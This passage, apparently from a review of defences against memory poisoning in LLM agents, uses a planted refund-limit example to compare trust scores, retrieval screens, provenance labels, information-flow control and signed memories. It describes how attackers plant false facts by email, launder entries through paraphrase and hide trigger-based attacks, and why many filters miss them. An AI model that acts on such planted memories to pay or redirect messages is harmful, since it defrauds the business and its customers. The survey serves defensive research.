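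The defence gave each candidate entry a trust score between 0 and 1. A guard model first assessed whether the agent's code was safe and relevant to the question. The system then adjusted the score by comparing the answer with the correct one in the test data, looking for phrases typical of poisoning, and optionally running the code again in isolation. Only entries with a high enough score were added to the memory. A working hospital would not have the correct answers, so the test gave the defence an advantage.

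The score also decays, so that old entries gradually lose influence. Sunil and colleagues do not give a formula, but a common form of decay halves the score after a fixed period:

current trust = initial trust × 2^(−age / half-life)

With a half-life of 180 days, the shop's true refund limit, stored 360 days ago with a trust of 1.0, now has a trust of 0.25. A false limit stored 90 days ago with a trust of 0.8 still has 0.57. If the threshold is 0.5, the system excludes the true limit and keeps the false one. Decay helps against old poison, but it also removes old facts that are still true, which helps recent attacks.

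The researchers ran 101 attack questions against the defence with each of two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the system considered 23 candidate entries and rejected all of them, including harmless ones. None received a trust score above 0.4. This kept poison out of the memory but left it empty, so the agent gained nothing from having one. The result is also weak evidence of whether the trust score can recognise poison, since only 2 of the 101 attack questions reached the scoring stage.

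With Gemini-2.0-Flash, the system rejected 69 of 151 candidates and stored 82, of which 54 (about two thirds) were malicious and 28 harmless. Every stored entry had a trust score of 1.0, so no threshold could have separated the malicious entries from the harmless ones, and checking the same scores again at retrieval would have removed nothing. The malicious entries contained a keyword on the input filter's list, so a match was evidently not enough to block an entry.

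Sunil and colleagues conclude that the system worked as a "confidence filter" rather than a security filter, because the guard gave high scores to whatever the model had high confidence in. The guard and the agent used the same model in each run, which may have made this worse, because a guard with the agent's weaknesses may well accept the same explanations.

Some systems assign trust to the agent that writes an entry rather than to the entry itself, so an agent can earn a good score through honest work before it starts to lie. *SuperLocalMemory* describes this as the hardest kind of poisoning to detect, and says that detection requires a statistical comparison with the agent's past behaviour.

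### Screening what arrives by email

Torres and colleagues studied an office assistant that reads its user's email and calendar and remembers what it finds. The attacker only has to send a message, and needs no access to the assistant, its memory or the user's account. In one example, an email claims that a colleague has a new address. The assistant stores the claim automatically, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

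The researchers tried 16 such scenarios on five memory systems with four models. The systems stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and it changed the assistant's behaviour about 60% of the time on average. ExpeL, which stores past attempts at tasks as examples, was the least affected. Two existing prompt injection detectors gave little protection against messages that described false facts or made polite requests. One caught none and the other caught 6%, although the second caught 85% of messages that gave orders.

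The proposed defence, AM-Sentry, has a policy for saving memories and a screen for retrieving them. The policy comes in three levels. At the first, a judge model decides only whether the information might be useful. At the second, the judge gives four scores between 0 and 1, for the entry's usefulness, the reliability of its information, its type and its origin. Two formulas combine them:

value = 0.6 × usefulness + 0.4 × reliability

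risk = type × (1 − origin)

The system saves the entry if its value is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1 and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction in such an email has a risk of 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, and the system rejects it. A plain fact has a type score of 0, so if the judge treats the false refund limit as a fact, its risk is 0 whoever sent it. If the judge also considers it essential but wholly unreliable, its value is 0.6, and the system saves it.

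The third level closes part of this gap by giving the judge a seven-item checklist, which includes the entry's source, whether it contradicts other memories and whether its claim can be verified. The system rejects an entry outright if the judge decides it could cause harm by changing what the agent does. A second judge then checks for signs that the entry has manipulated the first. But a genuine refund limit would also change what the agent does, so the first judge still has to determine which changes are legitimate.

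The retrieval screen removes memories that are irrelevant to the request or contradict trusted information. It also removes memories that contain directives or unverifiable claims from untrusted sources.

The third level admitted an average of 15% of the planted memories with three of the models but 77% with Llama-3.1-8B, which handled the detailed checklist poorly. With the retrieval screen added, the final attack success rate averaged less than 12% with each of the three stronger models and 20% with Llama. Torres and colleagues write that the strictest version "almost completely blocks" the attack, which overstates the result if as many as one attempt in nine still works.

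They measured usefulness with questions and tasks about a simulated working week, including changes to deadlines and contact details. For A-Mem, the system they discuss in most detail, the retrieval screen or the strictest policy usually lowered the score for matching the reference answers by only 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell more when Llama was the judge, because it blocked legitimate memories indiscriminately. The trade-off between security and usefulness therefore depended heavily on the judge. The averages may also miss some losses, since testing answers cannot reveal a missing memory that no question depends on.

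Torres and colleagues chose the weights in the formulas by intuition and tested the defence only against attackers who did not know about it. An attacker who knew about it could adapt to the checklist, so the reported rates are best read as applying only to the attacks tested.

### Attacks that wait

A planted entry may have no visible effect for many steps. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The study appeared in *IEEE Access*, according to *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), a Russian news report. The study covered four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoors that wait for a trigger, and slow drift.

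In an article that Stuff republished, Karimipour's colleague explains that attacks using slow drift or a trigger could pass evaluations of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. An agent's behaviour could also look worrying at one stage and better at the next before the attack took effect, so a tester might wrongly conclude that the danger had passed. The researchers recommend following an agent through a whole sequence of interactions. Their attacks were simulated, so the study cannot show how common such delays are in practice.

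A false entry may look harmless when it is stored and become harmful only when a particular request uses it, which is a reason to check entries again at retrieval. The delay between storage and use matters less if a check can detect the false entry as soon as it arrives.

Some researchers watch the agent's behaviour instead of the entry's wording. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, reports that when an agent's memory look-ups are visible, a successful attack on outgoing email requires the agent to look up a stored fact before it sends the message. A monitor can watch for that sequence, but an assistant that remembers colleagues' addresses would also follow it in honest work, so the monitor might still need to check whether the address was right. *DriftGuard* proposes measuring how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in the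 agent's behaviour. This could identify an influential entry that contains nothing suspicious, but true entries, such as a correct refund limit, can also be influential.

### Ten planted entries among ten thousand

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms if planted entries are rare. Suppose 10 of a store's 10,000 entries are planted, and a check catches 90% of planted entries and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate ones. It would flag 9 planted entries and about 500 legitimate ones.

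| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Legitimate | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 509 | about 9,491 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of about 509 flagged entries are planted, or 1.8%. If the system deletes everything it flags, it loses about 500 legitimate memories and still keeps one planted entry. If people review the flagged entries instead, they must read more than 50 for each planted one they find, and may stop paying attention long before the end.

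Benchmarks can hide this problem because they usually contain many attacks. In a test with equal numbers of planted and legitimate entries, about 95% of the same check's flags would be correct. For half its flags to be correct in the store of 10,000, the check would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 legitimate entries. PromptArmor, the best of the four tools that Dash and colleagues tested, caught 67.67% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless cases. At those rates, it would flag about 107 entries in this store, including 7 planted ones.

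A second check can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. If its errors were independent and its error rates were the same, it would reduce the 509 flagged entries to about 33, of which 8 would be planted. But features of a sentence that mislead one model are likely to mislead another.

Operators also need to know that the false alarm rate will hold in their own system. Deshmukh and Das say in *MemShield* that no existing defence guarantees a limit on false alarms that still holds when the underlying model changes. In the health-record study, the same defence rejected everything when used with one model, but with another, most of what it stored came from an attacker.

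### Evidence from outside the memory

Better models may avoid many of these errors, but a check that reads only the entry could still mistake a planted fact for a genuine one, just as the agent that retrieves it could. A planted refund limit, for example, can match a genuine one word for word.

Comparing a memory with others in the store may reveal a conflict, but not which entry is right. If an older entry gives a limit of 500 euros and a newer one gives 5,000, an attacker may have planted the newer entry, or a manager may have just raised the limit. A rule that always favours the older entry would block the genuine update as well as the attack, and a rule that always favours the newer one would admit both.

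A check can compare a memory with outside sources, such as an official policy database, a staff directory or a payment record, which provide evidence that the entry's wording cannot. Sunil and colleagues suggest using a database that the agent cannot change to check any claim that one patient's data has moved to another patient's record. In the refund example, checking the official policy would show whether the remembered limit is correct.

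Experiments support this reply. Models made much better decisions when Kwon gave them an accurate staff directory. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a student project at Stanford, Arora and Menon trained an attacker to plant credible memories that an agent would retrieve. The agent often retrieved the planted value but still gave the true one, because it could consult an authoritative tool.

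This protection depends on someone keeping the official record correct and out of the attacker's reach. The agent may not need to remember the refund limit at all, since it could read the official policy each time a customer asks for a refund. For such facts, reading the record directly is safer than checking a stored copy. Memory is most useful for facts recorded nowhere else, such as how a customer prefers to be contacted, but the only outside source for those may be the customer.

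## Defences that record where a memory came from

Source-based defences record where each memory entry came from and use that record to decide what the entry may influence. For example, a planted refund limit can have the same wording as a genuine one but come from an attachment sent by a stranger instead of from the manager's account.

### A label and a rule for passing it on

A source label has to depend on the channel a text arrived through, not on the text itself, because the attacker writes the text. Three levels are enough for the online shop: entries from the manager's account or the official policy database are trusted, agents' own conclusions come next, and anything from outside is untrusted. A mail tool may reproduce an outsider's message perfectly, but that does not make its claims trustworthy, so the attachment stays untrusted.

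Agents constantly turn old entries into new ones, so the system also needs a rule for the new entry's label:

trust of a new entry = lowest trust among everything used to produce it

The intake agent's note about the 5,000-euro limit is therefore untrusted, even though a trusted agent wrote it. If the system merges the note with the manager's rule that refunds go back to the customer's card, the merged entry is untrusted too. Summarising, rewording or copying an entry cannot raise its trust level.

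The label must then affect how an agent uses the entry. One option is to show the label to the model, which greatly reduced forbidden tool calls in tests by Zhan and colleagues. A stricter option is to have ordinary program code check the label before carrying out a tool call, because the wording of a memory cannot change the result of that check.

### From Biba's model to FIDES

The rule is much older than language models. In 1977, Kenneth Biba of MITRE described a way to protect data integrity in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*. Every program and piece of data has an integrity level. In the strict version, a program may not read data below its own level or write data above it. In a more flexible version, a program may read lower-level data, but its own level then drops to match, and it can no longer write above that new level. An agent that reads an outsider's attachment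 and then saves a note fits the flexible version well.

A related approach, information-flow control, labels data and uses the labels to restrict where the data may go and what it may influence. Dorothy Denning set out an early model in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Costa, Köpf and colleagues applied the approach to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Their system, FIDES, labels each item that enters the context window and checks the labels before the agent calls a tool. A shop could set a rule that the refunds agent may pay only if no untrusted data has influenced the decision.

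Under such a rule, a single untrusted email would block every later payment in the session. FIDES reduces this problem by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's context window. The model receives only a placeholder, which it can pass to a tool or to a separate, isolated model.

When Ahad and colleagues tested FIDES against their planted policy documents, it blocked the attack within a session in 99 of the 101 pairs that gave a usable result. But FIDES keeps its labels in the running program's memory, so they are lost when the session ends. The planted document stayed in the shared store without its label. A later session retrieved it as ordinary company knowledge in 101 of 110 attack pairs, and the attack succeeded in all 101. Ahad and colleagues developed a rival method, and FIDES was not designed for memory that outlasts a session.

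### Storing the label with the entry

The rival method, Memory-Persistent Information-Flow Control, labels a memory entry "external" when someone uploads the document from outside. The label is stored in the entry's metadata, so it remains after the session. Before an agent reads a retrieved external entry, the system removes any instructions in it about which data fields to include. The method blocked 107 of the 110 attack pairs.

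The paper's breakdown by subject is less favourable. The defence blocked all 24 attacks on financial reports and 13 of 15 attacks on health records with two of the models, but it failed on health records with two others. Those failures don't fit the total of three misses in 110, so the breakdown presumably covers a different set of tests. The labels survived in all 55 demonstrations, and Ahad and colleagues attribute the failures to the models, which still inferred from the vocabulary of earlier reports that they should include patient identifiers.

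The second change is also a content filter, although it applies only to external entries. It searches for patterns in the wording, so an attacker could evade it by rephrasing the instruction. The false refund limit contains no instruction about data fields, so it would reach the refunds agent unchanged. An agent can also summarise an external document and save the summary as an internal entry. The document's label survives the end of the session, but neither change passes it on to entries derived from the document.

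### Authority that rewording cannot raise

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, tries to close this gap. Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can transform an entry so that the defence gives it more authority, without the consent of a trusted party. If D(x) is the authority that a defence gives to entry x, and τ is any transformation available to the attacker, a non-malleable defence always satisfies

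D(τ(x)) ≤ D(x)

An attacker can exploit three kinds of transformation. An agent may restate the claim in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat a claim it received as input, or several planted entries may support one another. Louck's system, TMA-NM, applies the lowest-trust rule to the first two, so a summary of an untrusted page is untrusted, and so is the output of a tool that received untrusted input. For the third, it ignores untrusted entries when counting the entries that support a claim.

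Before a consequential action, such as a payment, the system looks at the value that matters for security, for example the recipient's account. It allows the action if at least one of these conditions holds:

- No untrusted memory led the agent to that value.
- At least two independent trusted sources confirm the value.
- The user has just approved this exact action. The approval covers the tool, the value and the amount, and works only once.

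This check could miss the false refund limit of 5,000 euros because it examines only the values in the tool call. A call to the payment tool contains a customer, an account and the amount of 1,200 euros. None of these values comes from the false limit, which only leads the agent to believe that it need not ask a manager. The check could catch the false limit if the shop also required the agent to submit the approval rule it had applied and that rule's source.

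### What the machine check covers

Louck described the system in TLA+, a formal language for specifying how a system may change state. A program called TLC then explored every state reachable by a small version with three memory slots, up to two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. In all 3,270 states, no untrusted entry authorised an action without the required confirmation or approval. When Louck replaced the rule with one based on an entry's content, TLC found that storing an untrusted entry, paraphrasing it and then acting on it broke the guarantee.

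The model behind that counterexample assumes that rewording can make a harmful entry look harmless, so the counterexample shows what follows if a content check can be fooled, but not how often that happens. A separate experiment gives some idea of the frequency. A judge model that allowed every legitimate action also allowed 25.9% of the disguised attacks, and a setting strict enough to stop all the attacks blocked every legitimate action too.

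To extend the result beyond three slots, Louck used TLC to check that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. The argument that this holds for any number of entries and sessions is partly by hand, and a complete machine-checked proof is left for future work. Part of the result is true by design, because the model's condition for acting is the security property itself. The check adds assurance that no other step, such as paraphrasing or confirming an entry, bypasses that condition.

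The guarantee assumes that every label is correct when the system first assigns it, that the attacker cannot break the cryptography, and that nobody has taken over the channel through which users approve actions. It also covers only one agent's memory, though Louck suggests that a federation of labelling authorities could extend the system to memory shared between agents.

### How the system did in tests

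Louck compared five rules across eight models, most of them released in 2025. Some attacks were direct, and others were laundered, meaning they used one of the three transformations.

| Rule | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
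| Trust based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Links to earlier entries | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Labels within a session only | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The zeros follow largely from the setup, in which the labels were correct and a fixed rule decided whether each action went ahead. Louck also wrote the rules that stand in for rival systems. For example, the rule for session labels treats the whole memory as trusted, and the rule for links trusts an entry whose origin is unclear. The table therefore compares principles under favourable conditions more than it compares finished products.

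A test with the memory product Mem0 is closer to real use. Mem0 rewrites what it stores, but the labels survived because TMA-NM kept them in its own record. Attacks succeeded in half of 96 runs without the defence and in none with it. Either way, 95 of 96 legitimate actions went through. In another test, where agents looked up information over several turns before acting, the defence cut the attack success rate from 61.7% to zero.

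These tests don't show how well the system can tell which memory led to an action. In some of them, Louck matched the text of memories to the values in tool calls, which an attacker could evade by disguising a value. Matching might also fail when an agent assembles an account number from several harmless-looking fragments. Louck proposes labelling individual values as they move through the program, but has not yet built this.

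### What SMSR certifies

Sharma's defence, Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval (SMSR), comes with a mathematical guarantee about how often a limited number of planted entries can change an answer. The first of its two parts is a signature. When an agent saves an entry by the normal route, a separate service uses a secret key to compute a tag from the text, the session and the time. At retrieval, the system discards entries without a valid tag. In tests, this reduced the success rate of attackers who wrote directly to the database from 93–100% to zero.

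The tag's signature proves only that an entry came through the normal route and that nobody has changed it since. The intake agent saved the false refund limit through that route, so the entry's signature is valid.

The second part limits the effect of a signed false entry. The system retrieves the 20 closest signed entries, draws 5 of them at random and has the agent answer from those 5. It does this five times. A judge model classifies each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer from the most common class.

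If 1 of the 20 entries is false, each draw includes it with a probability of 5/20, or 0.25. Sharma's proof treats the attack as successful if the false entry appears in at least three of the five draws:

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

Under the certificate, an attack with one false entry among 20 succeeds at most 10.4% of the time. In 450 trials, it succeeded 8.0% of the time. In a more realistic test, the agent itself wrote and signed false entries after an attacker had talked to it. SMSR reduced the attack's success rate in that test from 65.3% to 5.3%.

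The protection weakens quickly as false entries accumulate. The bound rises to 40.2% for two false entries among 20 and to 68.4% for three. The agents could bring the total to three themselves by writing two copies of the planted refund limit back to the store in their outputs. Sharma suggests limiting how much each user can write and rejecting near-duplicates.

The judge is a more basic problem. Each test scenario specified the correct answer and the attacker's answer in advance, but a shop whose agent has to look up the refund limit has no such answer key. The proof assumes that the judge's verdicts are right, so the guarantee does not apply if the judge cannot recognise the false answer. If the judge can recognise it, it could reject that answer immediately, without a vote.

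The proof also leaves out ties. With three classes and five answers, two malicious answers can tie with two answers from another class. If the system resolved every tie in the attacker's favour, the bound for one false entry would be the 36.7% probability that the entry appears in at least two draws. The measured rate of 8.0% suggests that this worst case is far from typical, and a rule for breaking ties would fix the problem.

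SMSR needs ten model calls per question instead of one, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%. An imitation of A-MemGuard, which has no certificate, let through only 3.8% of attacks in the same setting. The SMSR paper leaves signing messages between agents in a team for future work.

### Scope and time in a shared store

When agents share memory, it matters which of them may read an entry and whether a newer entry has replaced it, as well as where the entry came from. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes a store that handles all three. Each entry has a time, a scope that determines who may read it, and a provenance record that lists its writer and the entries it came from. The store also has propagation rules, which govern how an entry may pass from one agent or team to another.

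The researchers tested MemClaw, a commercial service that they built themselves, and did not compare it with other systems.

| What they checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Could they trace a chain of four entries back to the start, with the right writer at each step? | Yes, for 50 of 50 chains |
| Did agents find facts that a teammate had shared? | In 117 of 120 searches |
| Did agents in other teams find those facts? | In 0 of 80 searches |
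| Did searches in a separate test return entries outside the agent's scope? | In 72 of 164 searches |
| Did the newer of two conflicting entries replace the older, if the store accepted both? | In 90 of 90 cases |

The second-to-last test, which used secrets that only one team or one agent was meant to see, exposed a more serious gap. An agent that knew an entry's ID number could fetch it directly, even if the entry belonged to another team, because that part of the program checked only which customer organisation the agent belonged to. The developers fixed this the next day, and there was no unauthorised access in 36 attempts when the test was repeated.

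MemClaw could also make a false entry hard to correct, because it rejects new entries that closely resemble existing ones before it checks for contradictions. It rejected 206 of 400 writes in the test. Many were ordinary duplicates, but a contradiction often closely resembles the entry it contradicts. If the store already contained the planted limit of 5,000 euros, MemClaw might reject a manager's correction to 500 as a near-duplicate. Margalit and colleagues propose checking for contradictions first.

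Replacing old entries with newer ones also carries a risk that these tests did not cover. If the newer entry always replaces the older one, an outsider's false limit can replace the manager's true one. An entry should therefore be able to replace another only if its source has at least as much authority over the matter.

### Withdrawing an entry and everything built on it

Labels and scopes cannot prevent every false entry, so an operator also needs a way to remove one after discovering it. If agents have already used it to write other entries, the operator has to find those too. A derivation graph links each entry to the entries it came from, so the operator can start at the false entry and trace the entries derived from it.

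Suppose that the shop's store contains five entries:

| Entry | Content | Derived from |
|---|---|---|
| A | Refunds above 5,000 euros need a manager's approval | An outsider's attachment |
| B | Refunds go back to the customer's card | The manager's memo |
| C | Refund policy: approval above 5,000 euros; money goes back to the card | A and B |
| D | Standard reply: we can refund up to 5,000 euros straight away | C |
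| E | A regular customer prefers email | The customer's message |

When the operator withdraws A, the system follows its links to C and from there to D, and withdraws both. B and E stay. C also contained a true rule about cards, which the system can recover by rebuilding C from B alone. Marking the withdrawn entries as unusable is safer than deleting them, because the operator may have made a mistake and an investigator may want to read them.

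Now suppose that the complaints agent wrote D after reading C but did not declare C as a source. D then appears to have no source in the store. When the operator withdraws A, the system withdraws C but leaves D, the standard reply with the false limit. The next agent that retrieves D may save the limit again in a new entry with no link to A. D should also be labelled untrusted because C was, but without the link it looks like the agent's own conclusion.

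The 50 chains that Margalit and colleagues traced show that the service preserves the links it receives. They do not show how often agents declare their sources, because the test program declared every link itself. Li and colleagues found that this rate depends heavily on the model.

The surrounding program, rather than the agent, can record every entry that was in the context window when the agent wrote a new one. This catches the link from C to D, but it also links unrelated entries. If A happened to be in the context window when an agent saved the customer's preference for email (E), withdrawing A would also remove E. An operator could compromise by immediately withdrawing entries whose links the agent declared and holding the other linked entries for review.

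Withdrawing memories does not reverse what agents have already done with them. The shop has still paid 1,200 euros without approval. If the system also logs which entries each session retrieved, the operator can at least list the refunds that agents approved after retrieving A, C or D and check each one.

### Trusted sources that are wrong or compromised

A false statement can carry a correct label, a valid signature and a complete derivation, for example if the manager mistypes the limit or an attacker takes over the manager's account. The source-type gate that Li and colleagues tested has a similar weakness because it relies on official labels.

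The usual reply is to require more than one trusted source for important actions. Louck tested this by letting the attacker control some of them:

| Sources that the attacker controls | Confirmations required | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One | Two | 0% |
| Two independent ones | Two | 67% |
| Two that share an operator or data source, counted separately | Two | 67% |
| Two that share an operator or data source, counted as one | Two | 0% |
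| Two independent ones | Three | 0% |

Two databases that both copy from the manager's account are one source, so the system needs a record of such connections to count sources correctly. Louck's version records the administrative domain of each source, but a hidden dependency could still defeat it. Requiring more confirmations gives more protection but causes more interruptions. Louck recommends two confirmations for routine actions that the user can reverse, and three or more for large payments or changes to access rights.

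For the refund limit, even two independent sources may be hard to find, because the manager decides the policy and any other record of it probably comes from the manager. A second person could approve changes to the policy, as many companies already require for large payments. That would catch many typing errors and prevent an attacker from changing the policy with a single stolen account.

### Labels that spread too far

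Because the lowest level always wins, untrusted labels can spread through a store even if nobody attacks it. Suppose that 2% of entries are untrusted and that an agent writes each new entry from five others chosen at random. The share of new entries that are untrusted is then

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

If agents write the next generation of entries only from these, the share rises to about 40%, and to 92% in the generation after that. Real agents do not choose entries at random, and they keep using original ones, so the spread would normally be slower. But a team that summarises its own summaries could eventually have a store full of entries that no agent is allowed to act on.

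Operators can slow the spread of untrusted labels by storing facts separately. If the system had not merged the card rule with the outsider's limit, the card rule would still be trusted. Labelling individual values instead of the whole context window likewise keeps trusted information from being marked untrusted. However, a narrow label can miss a memory, such as the refund limit, that changed the agent's decision without supplying any of the values in its tool call. Labelling the whole context window would catch that influence but also block many harmless actions.

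Entries also need a way to regain trust. When Louck removed the option for trusted sources to confirm an entry, no attacks succeeded, but agents completed only 77% of legitimate tasks, down from 96%. With the option in place, they completed the same share as without any defence.

### Informing an answer without authorising an action

Some useful information comes only from untrusted sources. A supplier, for example, may announce a delay by email before it appears in any official record. A memory store that rejected all such information would be safer but much less useful.

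Louck's answer is to let an agent use an untrusted memory in a reply, with its source shown, but not to authorise a payment, change a setting or release data. The complaints agent could tell a colleague that an outside document gives the limit as 5,000 euros, but the refunds agent could not rely on that document to skip the manager's approval. If no trusted source can confirm a value, the agent asks the user to decide instead of permanently refusing the action.

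Louck did not measure how often two independent trusted sources exist in ordinary work, so the size of that burden is unknown. If such sources are rare, users will face many approval requests and may begin to accept them without reading them.

Answers can also do harm without any tool call. A customer who is told that the shop refunds up to 5,000 euros without approval may plan around it. Louck's system does not prevent this. In the tests, false memories still influenced answers, as they did under every other defence. Displaying the source gives readers a chance to doubt the claim, but only if they look at the source.

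In a team of agents, informing is harder to separate from acting, because one agent's answer is often another agent's input. If the complaints agent repeats the false limit in a message and the refunds agent treats it as the complaints agent's own knowledge, a memory that was only allowed to inform can lead to a payment. Messages, like stored entries, therefore have to carry the label, and the agent that receives them has to apply the same rule.
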